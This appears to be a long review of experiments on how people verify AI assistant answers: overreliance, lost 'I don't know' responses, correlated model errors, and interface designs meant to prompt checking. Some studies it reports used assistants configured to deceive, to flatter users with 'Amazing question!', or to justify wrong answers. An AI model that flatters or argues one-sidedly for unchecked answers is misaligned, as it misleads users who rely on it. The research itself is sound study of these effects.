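Skipping the video was often a sensible way to save time when the assistant was helpful. People finished about 10% faster with short videos and 25% faster with longer ones, and those who didn't watch the relevant part lost little accuracy. When the assistant turned deceptive, people answered 45% of the questions on short videos and 60% of those on longer ones without watching the relevant part, and got only about a fifth of them right.

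Watching seems to have protected people from most of the deception, but they chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways. Even the watchers were somewhat less accurate than people without AI. This fits the control-room experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which some people opened the right readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Møller and colleagues also logged whether people watched the relevant part before or after asking the assistant, information that field data usually lack. People who watch it after reading the assistant's answer can test that answer, but those who watch it first have already found the answer themselves and may be using the assistant to check it.

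### Giving up "I don't know"

A search can also end in "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes this less common. In five experiments with 3,132 people, each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

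In Study 1a, people who could ask the AI each question said "I don't know", or something equivalent, 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without AI. The AI had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers used answers they had recorded earlier. In that study, people said "I don't know" 3% of the time with AI and 44% without it.

In Study 4, an AI suggestion appeared automatically with each question, much as an AI Overview does. The share was 1% with AI and 35% without it.

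The AI also replaced some knowledge that people already had. The share of right answers fell from about 28% without AI to about 10% with AI when nothing was at stake. If only people who would have said "I don't know" had taken its suggestions, the share would not have fallen, so many people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

A person who copied every AI suggestion would score about that low. Marcoccia and colleagues treated all 18 recorded suggestions as wrong, but two of them, a green turtle and a white uniform with blue trim, match entries on their own list of acceptable answers. Copying would therefore give a right answer up to 11% of the time.

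In Study 2, people rated how sure they were of each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it. People without AI were right 28% of the time, close to their average confidence, while people with AI were right only 10% of the time.

Confidence did not rise like this in the video experiment, where it averaged about 4.5 out of 5 with or without an assistant. This is probably because people without AI could find the answers in the videos and so were already sure, whereas people trying to remember a minor detail from a film had little to rely on but their memory. An AI answer may therefore raise confidence most when people have no other good source.

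These results don't show that tone made the difference, because the recorded suggestions were plain statements and nobody saw a hedged version. Adding a group that saw the same suggestions prefaced with "I'm not sure, but" would show how much of the change comes from having an answer and how much comes from its tone.

The choice of questions also limits what the experiments can show about ordinary use. The researchers used questions the AI would get wrong so they could rule out that people did well by deferring to it, but the participants didn't know it would be wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three stronger assistants, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others, so someone used to those assistants had some reason to expect a good answer. We also don't know whether "I don't know" responses would fall as far with an AI that is usually right.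 If they did, most of the answers that replaced them would be correct.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on reasoning problems adapted from the test that includes the bat-and-ball question. They could ask a chatbot for help or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others.

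People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating its judgment as one's own, so that the answer replaces both intuition and careful thought. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task but stays in charge, as when using a calculator.

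The experiments measured people's answers more directly than how carefully they checked the chatbot's. Someone who accepts the chatbot's answer at once and someone who studies its explanation and finds it convincing would both be more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong. But the bat-and-ball problem makes immediate acceptance more plausible, because one addition is enough to expose the wrong answer. People who accepted a wrong answer to it either didn't do the addition or didn't act on the result.

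Shaw and Nave accept that surrender need not be irrational, and their own results show why. If the chatbot is right with probability q and people respond as they did in the first experiment, having it changes their accuracy by

25q − 15(1 − q) percentage points

The average gain in accuracy is positive whenever q, the share of questions the chatbot gets right, is above 0.375. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would gain 21 points on average, even though they would follow some of its errors. They might do better still by checking its answers, if checking took little effort. But a fall in accuracy on the questions the chatbot gets wrong doesn't by itself show that people defer too much.

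### Do people take more care when more is at stake?

According to the value-of-checking formula, people should check more when a mistake has worse consequences. Marcoccia and colleagues tested part of this in Studies 2 to 4 by paying some participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducting 10 cents for a wrong one, and paying nothing for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns 10p − 10(1 − p) cents on average, so people should answer only if p is above one half.

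| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, where the instructions explained the payments only once, stakes did not reliably change how often people said "I don't know". In Studies 3 and 4, a reminder appeared with every question, and the share who said it rose by about 6 percentage points among people with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of stakes, but found no reliable sign of this in any of the three studies.

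Deferring to the AI cost participants money. Based on the averages and the payment rule in Study 3, a person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for a person without it. The stakes were substantial relative to the base payment of 30 pence, but tiny compared with those of a medical decision.

People with AI may have acted sensibly given what they believed. Their average confidence in Study 2 was 74 when money was at stake. Someone who really has a 74% chance of being right should answer, and would expect to gain about 5 cents per question, but people with AI lost about 6 cents.

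Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having an answer available lowers how certain people need to be before they respond. The confidence figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people need as much certainty as before but the AI's answer makes them feel more certain. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing equally confident people with and without AI. If those with AI still say "I don't know" less often, they need less certainty to respond.

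Having money at stake made people rely on the AI less. In Study 2, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions with money at stake, compared with 5.4 without. In Study 3, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. In Study 4, people couldn't avoid seeing the advice, but they gave twice as many right answers when money was at stake, so some of them must have rejected it.

The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked elsewhere, so these results can't show that stakes led to more searching. If stakes had led people to search the web, accuracy should also have risen among people without AI. It did in Study 2 but not in Studies 3 and 4, which suggests that people with AI improved mainly by trusting their own memory more. This test is weak, though, because such details are hard to find online.

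In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered rewards and told people after each problem whether they were right. Performance improved, but people were still less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than they would have been without it. Because the rewards and feedback came together, the experiment can't show how much each helped. The feedback also made errors much more visible than they usually are to someone asking a chatbot about a medicine.

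The stakes vary far more in real searches than in 10-cent questions. Before starting the field experiment reported in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered a plan to compare different types of query. That comparison could show whether overviews replace as many visits for questions about drug interactions as for questions about opening hours. If people take the stakes into account, overviews should replace fewer visits for the medical questions.

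## Who checks, and does checking correct the errors?

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether people checked depended far more on who they were than on what the chatbot told them. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some but not all. A page of Google results counted as a visit, so even the 82 may sometimes have only glanced at a list of links.

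### People who always check and people who never do

The chatbot's first answer was wrong half the time, but there was no detectable difference in how often people opened a website after right and wrong answers. The estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with the odds of opening one being anywhere from about two-fifths lower to two-thirds higher when the answer was right. Only the 54 people who checked some answers but not others could have looked up wrong answers more often than right ones.

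People described themselves as more selective than this. When the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have used another chatbot instead of a website to check, but the gap between 115 and 54 is another reason to be careful with self-reports.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other sources. Compared with someone of average trust, someone one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary website and a third the odds of opening another AI source. They were more likely, however, to send another message to the experiment's own chatbot, the source they were supposed to be checking.

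Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude people brought to the experiment, but they measured it at the end. By then, anyone who had checked carefully would have found several of the chatbot's errors and had good reason to trust it less. Some of the association between trust and checking may therefore exist because checking lowered trust. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more followed their chatbot's wrong answers more often.

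A 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. Workers who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported doing less critical thinking about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported doing more.

The second result does not necessarily contradict the experiments by Desender and colleagues, in which people who felt surer looked for less information. Those experiments measured people's confidence in a particular answer, while the survey measured their confidence that they could do the task. An accountant who could have written a tax summary unaided is well placed to notice errors in the AI's version. The survey relied on workers' own accounts of their thinking, and they may have felt most confident in the AI on easy tasks that needed little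 scrutiny.

Yazan and colleagues had the chatbot open with "Amazing question!" and add emojis and emotional words for about half of the participants. This didn't measurably change whether people opened other sources, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The estimate for right answers was almost as large, though it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree with the chatbot more, whether it is right or wrong. If so, it mainly affects which source people decide to believe, and a study that counted only website visits would miss the effect.

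### What sets off a check

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI assistants for half an hour each. The participants thought aloud while working on tasks they had already planned, and didn't know the study was about checking.

Participants often checked when something seemed wrong, such as a claim that contradicted what they knew, a summary that didn't sound like the paper it summarized, or two list items that had been merged into one. This kind of targeted checking works only for errors that look odd to the reader. Participants who were new to a topic often didn't check at all, although they were the least able to spot an error by reading. One came across a research method she had never heard of and took its novelty as a sign that it was useful.

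Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for something like a paper or thesis. This can save a lot of effort, because people never use much of what they read early in their research. But they may go on believing the unchecked claim in the meantime, and may never check it.

People could also stop checking after finding one quotation accurate. A participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations looked up a later one, decided it was correct, and didn't check the next two. One accurate quotation is weak evidence that the next will be accurate, and hardly enough reason to stop checking. If a person initially considers every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, one accurate quotation should raise their estimate of the chance that the next is accurate from 50% to 67%.

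Some checks failed because they were hard to carry out. Links led to missing or unrelated pages, and some references didn't exist. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then dropped the word "theory" and found the passage. Assistants often paraphrase, so failing to find the exact words doesn't show that a claim is false.

Six participants noticed an inaccuracy and let it stand. One saw that a summary named GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, and decided the difference didn't matter for her purpose. Leaving an error uncorrected is reasonable when acting on it would do no harm. With only 16 participants, the study can't show how common any of this is, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that thinking aloud reveals few of the quick decisions not to check.

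### More checking without more right answers

If checking corrects errors, people who check more should be right more often. The table shows how the odds of a right answer changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each activity in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. A value of 1 means no change.

| Activity | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting other AI sources | 1.7 (reliable) | 1.1 | 1.2 (reliable) |
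| Visiting ordinary websites | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Sending the chatbot more messages | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 (reliable) |

Checking other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy overall, but not reliably when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a check matters most. This is consistent with a second AI often confirming a right answer but less often exposing a wrong one. However, the estimates are too imprecise to show that the association differed between the chatbot's right and wrong answers.

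People who generally opened more AI sources were right more often, but a given person was no more likely to be right on the questions where they opened more than usual. The visits themselves may therefore not explain the association. People who like to consult several AI sources may be better at this kind of question for other reasons. The visits may also have helped, but if people opened more sources when they were struggling, that would hide the gain.

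The design of the questions helps explain why ordinary websites made so little difference. The researchers chose topics on which online sources conflict, and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The researchers' answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and several sources call elephants the first. A participant whose chatbot answered "elephants" could easily find a page with the same answer. Participants mentioned agreement between sources more often than any other test.

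These questions are a hard case, and checking websites probably corrects more errors when the web is mostly right. The hardest question, which asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, was also open to argument. The researchers accept that Estonia in 2000 would be right on a looser reading than theirs, so someone who checked carefully could have given an answer that was marked wrong.

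Knowing how chatbots work seems to have helped people more with judging evidence than with looking for it. People who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were no more likely to open other sources, but they were right more often when the chatbot was wrong.

### When searching makes beliefs worse

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments on news articles. In the first, they gave about 3,000 Americans popular articles less than two days old and encouraged a random half to search online before judging them. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. People encouraged to search rated a larger share of the false or misleading articles as true, by 5.7 percentage points, a 19% increase.

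In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. Everyone in this experiment searched, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts, but the randomised experiments found effects in the same direction. Searching did about as much harm when people judged the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checks had had time to appear, and when they judged articles about COVID-19.

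In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results with a browser extension. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for a true article. People who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites believed false articles more than people who hadn't searched, but those who saw only very reliable sites did not. This comparison wasn't randomised, because people's own search terms partly determined what they saw.

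The researchers explain the pattern with data voids, which are topics or phrases for which a search engine finds little reliable material. Unreliable sites often repeat one another's stories in the same distinctive words, while reputable outlets may use different words or never cover the story. For example, one false article used the phrase "engineered famine". Among searches that mentioned famine, 63% of those that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of the others did. Overall, 77% of searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Pasting a chatbot's sentence into a search engine could cause the same problem, so it is probably safer to search in one's own words.

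Searching also made people believe true articles more, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. On that experiment's figures, searching would add more true beliefs than false ones as long as fewer than about 56% of the articles were false. In the second experiment, belief in true articles rose by only about 2 points and belief in false ones by 7, so the threshold would be about 23%. Searching therefore isn't always harmful overall, but it was a poor way to tell true from false on these recent stories.

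Unlike a false news story, a chatbot's error often hasn't been copied across the web. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such errors by asking 560 Americans to rate the accuracy of AI answers to general questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Some saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results, and some ran a search themselves. The table gives the average rating, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

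| AI answer | No search results | Google results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly wrong | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more doubtful of wrong answers, and searching for themselves also made them more confident in right ones. The main difference from the news experiments is probably the quality of the search results, about 91% of which contained a correct answer. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* also found that misleading videos lost credibility after people searched the internet, but it compared the same 104 people before and after searching and had no group that didn't search.

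But the improvement was modest. Even though a correct answer was usually available, people still rated the slightly wrong answers above the middle of the scale on average. People who searched for themselves were also the most confident in their ratings of right and badly wrong answers. Searching can make people feel they have dealt with the risk of error when they have only reduced it.

### Do different assistants make the same mistakes?

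Asking a second chatbot is quick, and one of the academic researchers was reassured when two assistants made some of the same points. Such agreement is weaker evidence that the points are correct if the assistants tend to be wrong about the same things.

Suppose two assistants each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of questions. If they make exactly the same errors, both are wrong on 10%. The middle row of the table uses a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, so both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6%.

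| Relation between the errors | Both wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right | Share of the first assistant's errors that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 98.8% | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 6% | 93.4% | 40% |
| Identical | 10% | 90% | 0% |

The last column gives the maximum value of d, the chance that a check catches an error, for this kind of check. Even when the two assistants contradict each other, the user learns only that one of them is wrong. If they are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be wrong, so the user needs another source to find out which one is.

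The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors. Using models from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

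Small open models would give the most independent second opinion on leading models' answers, since the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But they may not be the most useful checkers, because they were wrong about a third of the time and many of their objections would be false alarms.

Studies that use exam questions have found similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) included an exploratory comparison of GPT with three Claude models. The two smaller Claude models picked the same wrong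 answers as GPT more often than chance would predict.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested majority voting among 15 models that answered 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual majority was right 84.3% of the time, and on average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a user polling them could not have known which one.

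Bad test questions probably inflate these figures. If the official answer is wrong, good models will all seem to make the same mistake. Manrique and colleagues found one question whose answer read "thirty percent (10%)", and others that depended on a document the models hadn't seen. The problem grows as models improve, because flawed questions then make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

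Measurements on other tasks are harder to compare. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and says the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research, and surprising events push everyone's errors in the same direction, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of questions.

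More encouragingly, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that when AI models reviewed work for problems, 52.2% of the findings overlapped between reviews by the same model, compared with 37% to 46% between reviews by different models. By this measure, a different model adds more new findings than another review by the same model, though the paper presents the overlap as a description and not as a test of whether models share errors.

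Web search could increase or reduce the overlap between two assistants' errors. They should share fewer errors if they find different reliable pages, but will repeat the same mistake if they both find the same misleading page. The questions about elephants and dolphins show how easily that could happen.

### What a check needs in order to work

A check corrects an error only if the new source doesn't repeat the error, the person notices the conflict, and the person changes their mind. Any one of these steps can fail. A second chatbot may make the same mistake. A reader may skim past the right answer on a page, as some students did with the readings in the control-room experiments. Someone who sees the contradiction may still believe the first answer.

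A check corrects an error only if the source contradicts the error, the reader notices the contradiction, and the reader accepts the correction. The chance of this is the product of the chances of the three steps, each given that the previous ones succeeded. For example, if a website contradicts 90% of an assistant's errors, and the reader notices 70% of those contradictions and accepts the correction in 80% of the cases they notice, the check corrects 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, of the errors. If the reader instead asks a second chatbot that contradicts only 40% of the errors, and the other two rates stay the same, the check corrects about 22%.

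Being willing to change their minds helps people only if they can also tell good evidence from bad. In the second experiment by Aslett and colleagues, people who had correctly judged a false article to be false were about three times as likely to change their minds as people who had misjudged one. Those who abandoned a correct judgment were open-minded, but they gave too much weight to pages that repeated the false story.

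A pharmacist is independent of the chatbot and can point out a conflict directly, but the person taking the blood-pressure tablet still has to be willing not to take the ibuprofen.

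## Which design changes lead people to check where it matters?

A fair test of a design change would report how much people check, whether they check wrong answers more than right ones, how often they end up right, and whether the design slows them down or makes them less satisfied. Most experiments report only two or three of these.

These experiments also tend to use assistants that are wrong on a quarter to a half of the questions. Such high error rates favour any design that makes people more suspicious, including the random hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

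### Marking the doubtful parts

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use an AI search tool to compare pairs of cars. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a measurement shaded red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the red shading too, with the more probable numbers shaded green. The tool was reliable for the first two comparisons but often gave a wrong measurement in the third.

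On that third comparison, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red shading and 58% of those who saw both colours. The shading also led people to check more often when the answer was likely to be wrong. Among people with shading who began by asking the tool to compare both cars outright, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was likely to be wrong, compared with 5 of 24 when it was right. Only 2 of the 19 people who asked the same kind of question without shading followed it up, and the tool's errors did not affect how often they did so.

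The drawbacks were fairly small. Both groups with shading took longer over the third comparison, and people who saw both colours were slightly slower on the easy ones too. Average ratings of the experience were 4.2 out of 5 with plain text, 3.9 with red shading and 3.7 with both colours, but those differences could be due to chance.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Guessing between two cars would be right half the time, and in the first experiment, 93% of people with an ordinary search engine got a similar comparison right. The follow-up questions also worked unusually well. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third comparison, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. A real assistant may repeat its error, as the small model in Tran's test usually did. The experiment is good evidence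 that shading can make people check again, but not that asking the same assistant again will help.

Highlighting helped less in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which used two difficult question-answering tasks, one based on the American law-school entrance test. Marking uncertain words reduced overreliance and slowed people down, but it didn't make them better overall at choosing when to rely on the AI. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen worked better on the law-school questions and didn't reliably slow people down. This is surprising because the constant "Verify" reminder failed in Skitka's experiment. Any benefit from the disclaimer probably comes from making people more careful in general.

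### When the signal is wrong or missing

How well highlighting works depends on the quality of the signal behind it. Spatharioti and colleagues used GPT-3, already an old model at the time, because OpenAI's newer models didn't provide the probabilities they needed. They warn that these probabilities don't always match how often a model is right, and that training on people's preferences can make the match worse.

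Warren and colleagues tested the effects of unreliable confidence signals. They showed each of 5,151 Americans one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, physics, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including a labetalol answer that gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

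People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. In the same groups, they rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, and ratings often didn't differ reliably from those of people who saw no indicator.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator made no reliable difference to trust, but people lost more trust in the chatbot when a wrong answer had been marked as high confidence than when it had been marked as low. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers prefer cautious signals. That advice depends on users finding out about the error, as everyone in the experiment did. The experiment also didn't measure checking, so we can't tell from it whether any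 of the labels would have led people to consult another source.

A missing signal causes a different problem, because people may assume an unmarked answer is safe. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and its software marks 6 of those errors and 9 of the 90 right answers as doubtful. An unmarked answer is then about 95% likely to be right, so users have good reason to worry about it a little less, but 4 of the 85 unmarked answers are still wrong.

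Whether the marks help depends on how much people checked before. If a check catches an error 80% of the time, a user who never checked used to miss all 10 errors and now misses about 5 by checking only the marked answers. A user who checked all 100 answers used to miss 2 errors and now misses about 5, but makes only 15 checks. Accepting more missed errors for fewer checks may be reasonable for questions about shop hours but not for questions about medicines.

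### Explanations, links and contradictions

An assistant can also give people evidence to judge, most commonly as links, but people can take a link as proof without opening it. *Human Trust in AI Search* reports an experiment with 4,927 Americans in which adding reference links made people trust AI search results more. The increase was just as large when the links were broken or the references invented.

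*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested real links that mostly led to accurate pages. In the study, 308 people each answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional assistant, which was right on half of the questions, gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

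| What came with the answer | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the assistant more, whether it was right or wrong. They also seemed to satisfy people's curiosity. About two-thirds of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after an answer with no explanation, but only 28% did after an explanation, and that figure was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. These figures reflect only what people said they would ask, but they fit the idea that people stop checking sooner when an answer is fuller.

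Links protected people better against errors, but did not lead them to check more when the assistant was wrong. When links came without an explanation, people opened at least one for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened at least one whenever they could. When the assistant was wrong, people who had links but didn't open them answered correctly 24.2% of the time. Those who opened a link did better, but were still right only 37.0% of the time, and they may have been more careful anyway.

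Whether to add an explanation to links depends on how accurate the assistant is. People did best with links alone when the assistant was wrong, and with links and an explanation when it was right. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, showing both would produce more right answers overall once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with links alone. Removing explanations to prevent overreliance would therefore make users of a good assistant less accurate.

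Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the assistant wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so those questions may have been easier. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so software that pointed contradictions out might lead people to check wrong answers while leaving most right ones alone. It would miss any error that the assistant explained consistently, which were nine of the twelve in this experiment.

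### Showing the passage instead of arguing for it

Checking an answer through a link takes a lot of effort because the reader has to open a page and find the right sentence. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five earlier studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. If that holds for written answers, the most useful evidence is the kind that helps readers spot errors quickly.

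Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence. They asked 162 Americans to judge 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and the third saw an explanation from a second AI.

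The table's last two rows are estimates worked out from the groups' overall accuracy and how often they accepted the answers.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

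Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but people with AI explanations missed far more errors, while people with paragraphs rejected more right answers. Those with explanations were just as confident in their judgments as everyone else, and they trusted the first AI more.

With a more accurate AI, the choice between paragraphs and explanations would depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 90% of the answers are right and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. For every 100 answers, people using paragraphs would reject about 12 more right answers than people using explanations, but would accept 4 fewer wrong ones. Paragraphs would be the better aid only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a drug dose, but is less likely for a shop's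 opening hours.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had told that AI to justify the answer. It still sometimes objected to a wrong answer. An AI that tried to find errors would probably have done better, so the result is a reason to be wary of one-sided explanations but not of every AI checker. The researchers also left out articles for which people hadn't opened the evidence, so the figures don't show how often people would look at it in daily life.

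Three-paragraph excerpts can leave out something important. When answers summarised several points, people with the full article judged them more accurately than people with AI explanations. People with excerpts fell in between, though they didn't differ reliably from those with the full article. If the assistant's answer about the blood-pressure tablet appeared next to a warning from the packet's leaflet, the warning would be quick to read and hard to miss. It would help only if the assistant picked the right one. If it quoted a line about occasional use and left out the one about water tablets, the quotation would make a bad answer look well supported.

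People may not use good evidence even when it is on the screen. In *Exploring user behavior and validation proficiency*, 15 people judged ChatGPT's answers about Alzheimer's disease. When they had Google results to help, they tended to view both right and wrong answers favourably. But only 2 of the 30 answers were wrong, so the study offers little evidence about how people handle errors.

### Making people think first

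A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts people before they can accept an AI's answer. It might make them wait, or commit to an answer of their own before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs. People were asked to pick the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate to a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI misjudged the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

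When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time with ordinary AI explanations and 48% of the time with a forcing design. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% with ordinary explanations to 27% with a forcing design. But people who had no AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm.

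Forcing also didn't improve performance across all questions. People picked the right ingredient 56% of the time with explanations and 57% with forcing. Those averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when the AI was wrong. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that forcing could lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more often.

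Later tests are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* describes a test in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. Buçinca and colleagues had found signs of this pattern. When the AI was wrong, forcing reliably helped people who enjoy thinking to find the best overall replacement but did not reliably help people who enjoy it less, although both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

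Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to longer tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

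People who answered questions about assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered what-if questions. Neither group differed reliably from people who answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the exercises reduced overreliance. One analysis links the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback, although the raw averages favour them. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so choosing an exercise by user preference would have meant choosing the one with more missed errors.

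Forcing can help people use what they already know, but it gives them no new evidence about an unfamiliar medicine.

### Buttons that check the answer

*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, tested an interruption that does lead people to evidence. The study had 477 people ask one question of an AI health assistant that always gave false information. The assistant was either very conversational or less so. Some people saw a small warning icon, some could not continue until they clicked a button that checked the answer, some could click the button if they wished, and some had none of these aids.

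The more conversational style made people trust the false answers more, and the icon alone wasn't enough to counter this. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and that nearly half of those given the choice clicked it.

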